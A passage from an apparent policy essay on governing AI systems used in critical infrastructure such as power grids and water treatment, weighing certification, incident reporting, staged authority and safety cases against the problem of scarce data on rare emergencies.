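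This would give a regulator something to check, but it has serious weaknesses. With only 20 events, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. It depends on how engineers sort the events. If they put every disturbance into one category called "voltage problem", the estimate falls to zero, even though the data are no better. The formula assumes that future disturbances will come from the same distribution as past ones, and it ignores severity, so the missing 10% could include the worst blackout. Adding simulated events to the count would not help, because engineers can simulate only the kinds they think of.

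A provider could instead narrow the system's purpose. If the instructions limit the system to normal operation, its data need not represent emergencies. This is sensible when the data are poor, but people or hand-written rules must then handle emergencies, and something must detect when to switch to them.

### Four ways to manage the missing evidence

**Certification** means checking a system against a standard before anyone uses it. A certifier could check that the utility had listed the gaps in its data, pooled its records with other companies and tested the model on known kinds of failure. Certification sets a minimum for every provider, but it cannot cover emergencies that neither the provider nor the certifier imagined. The AI Act's version is weaker because it lets providers of most AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems without an outside body.

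The AI Act's rules on **incident reporting** will require providers to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. These reports could help every utility if regulators share the technical details. But they come after the damage, and a rule limited to serious incidents leaves out near misses, which are more common. Aviation already has a wider system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976.

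**Staged authority** gives a system more control as its record improves, as California's permits do. The utility's model could first run alongside the existing controls without affecting them, then make recommendations, and later act within narrow limits. This reduces the harm from early mistakes, but a system may earn a good record without facing an emergency. If serious disturbances happen on average once every five years, a one-year trial has about an 82% chance of including none. Fifty similar utilities running the same trial could expect about ten disturbances between them. Even then, trials in which the model has no control would not show how the grid responds to its actions.

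Requiring driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles without an injury before each new stage of a trial could catch common faults, but that is far short of the 3.9 million miles needed to show that they match the injury rate of human drivers.

**A safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is the best answer to the data problem because it need not show that the data cover every emergency. Suppose a trained model adjusts the chlorine in drinking water, and a separate device keeps the dose between a safe minimum and maximum. The case can then rest largely on evidence that the device works independently of the model and that its limits suit the water supply. Engineers would not need examples of every mistake the model could make.

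This approach works less well on a grid, where disconnecting customers can help in one emergency but do harm in another, such as the Iberian blackout. If no simple limit separates safe actions from dangerous ones, the utility has a strong reason to use the model only for advice.

A safety case can also give false reassurance if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. A utility whose model has performed well for years could make the same mistake. Regulators should have independent engineers look for emergencies that the safety case leaves out, and should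 review the case again when the grid or the model changes.
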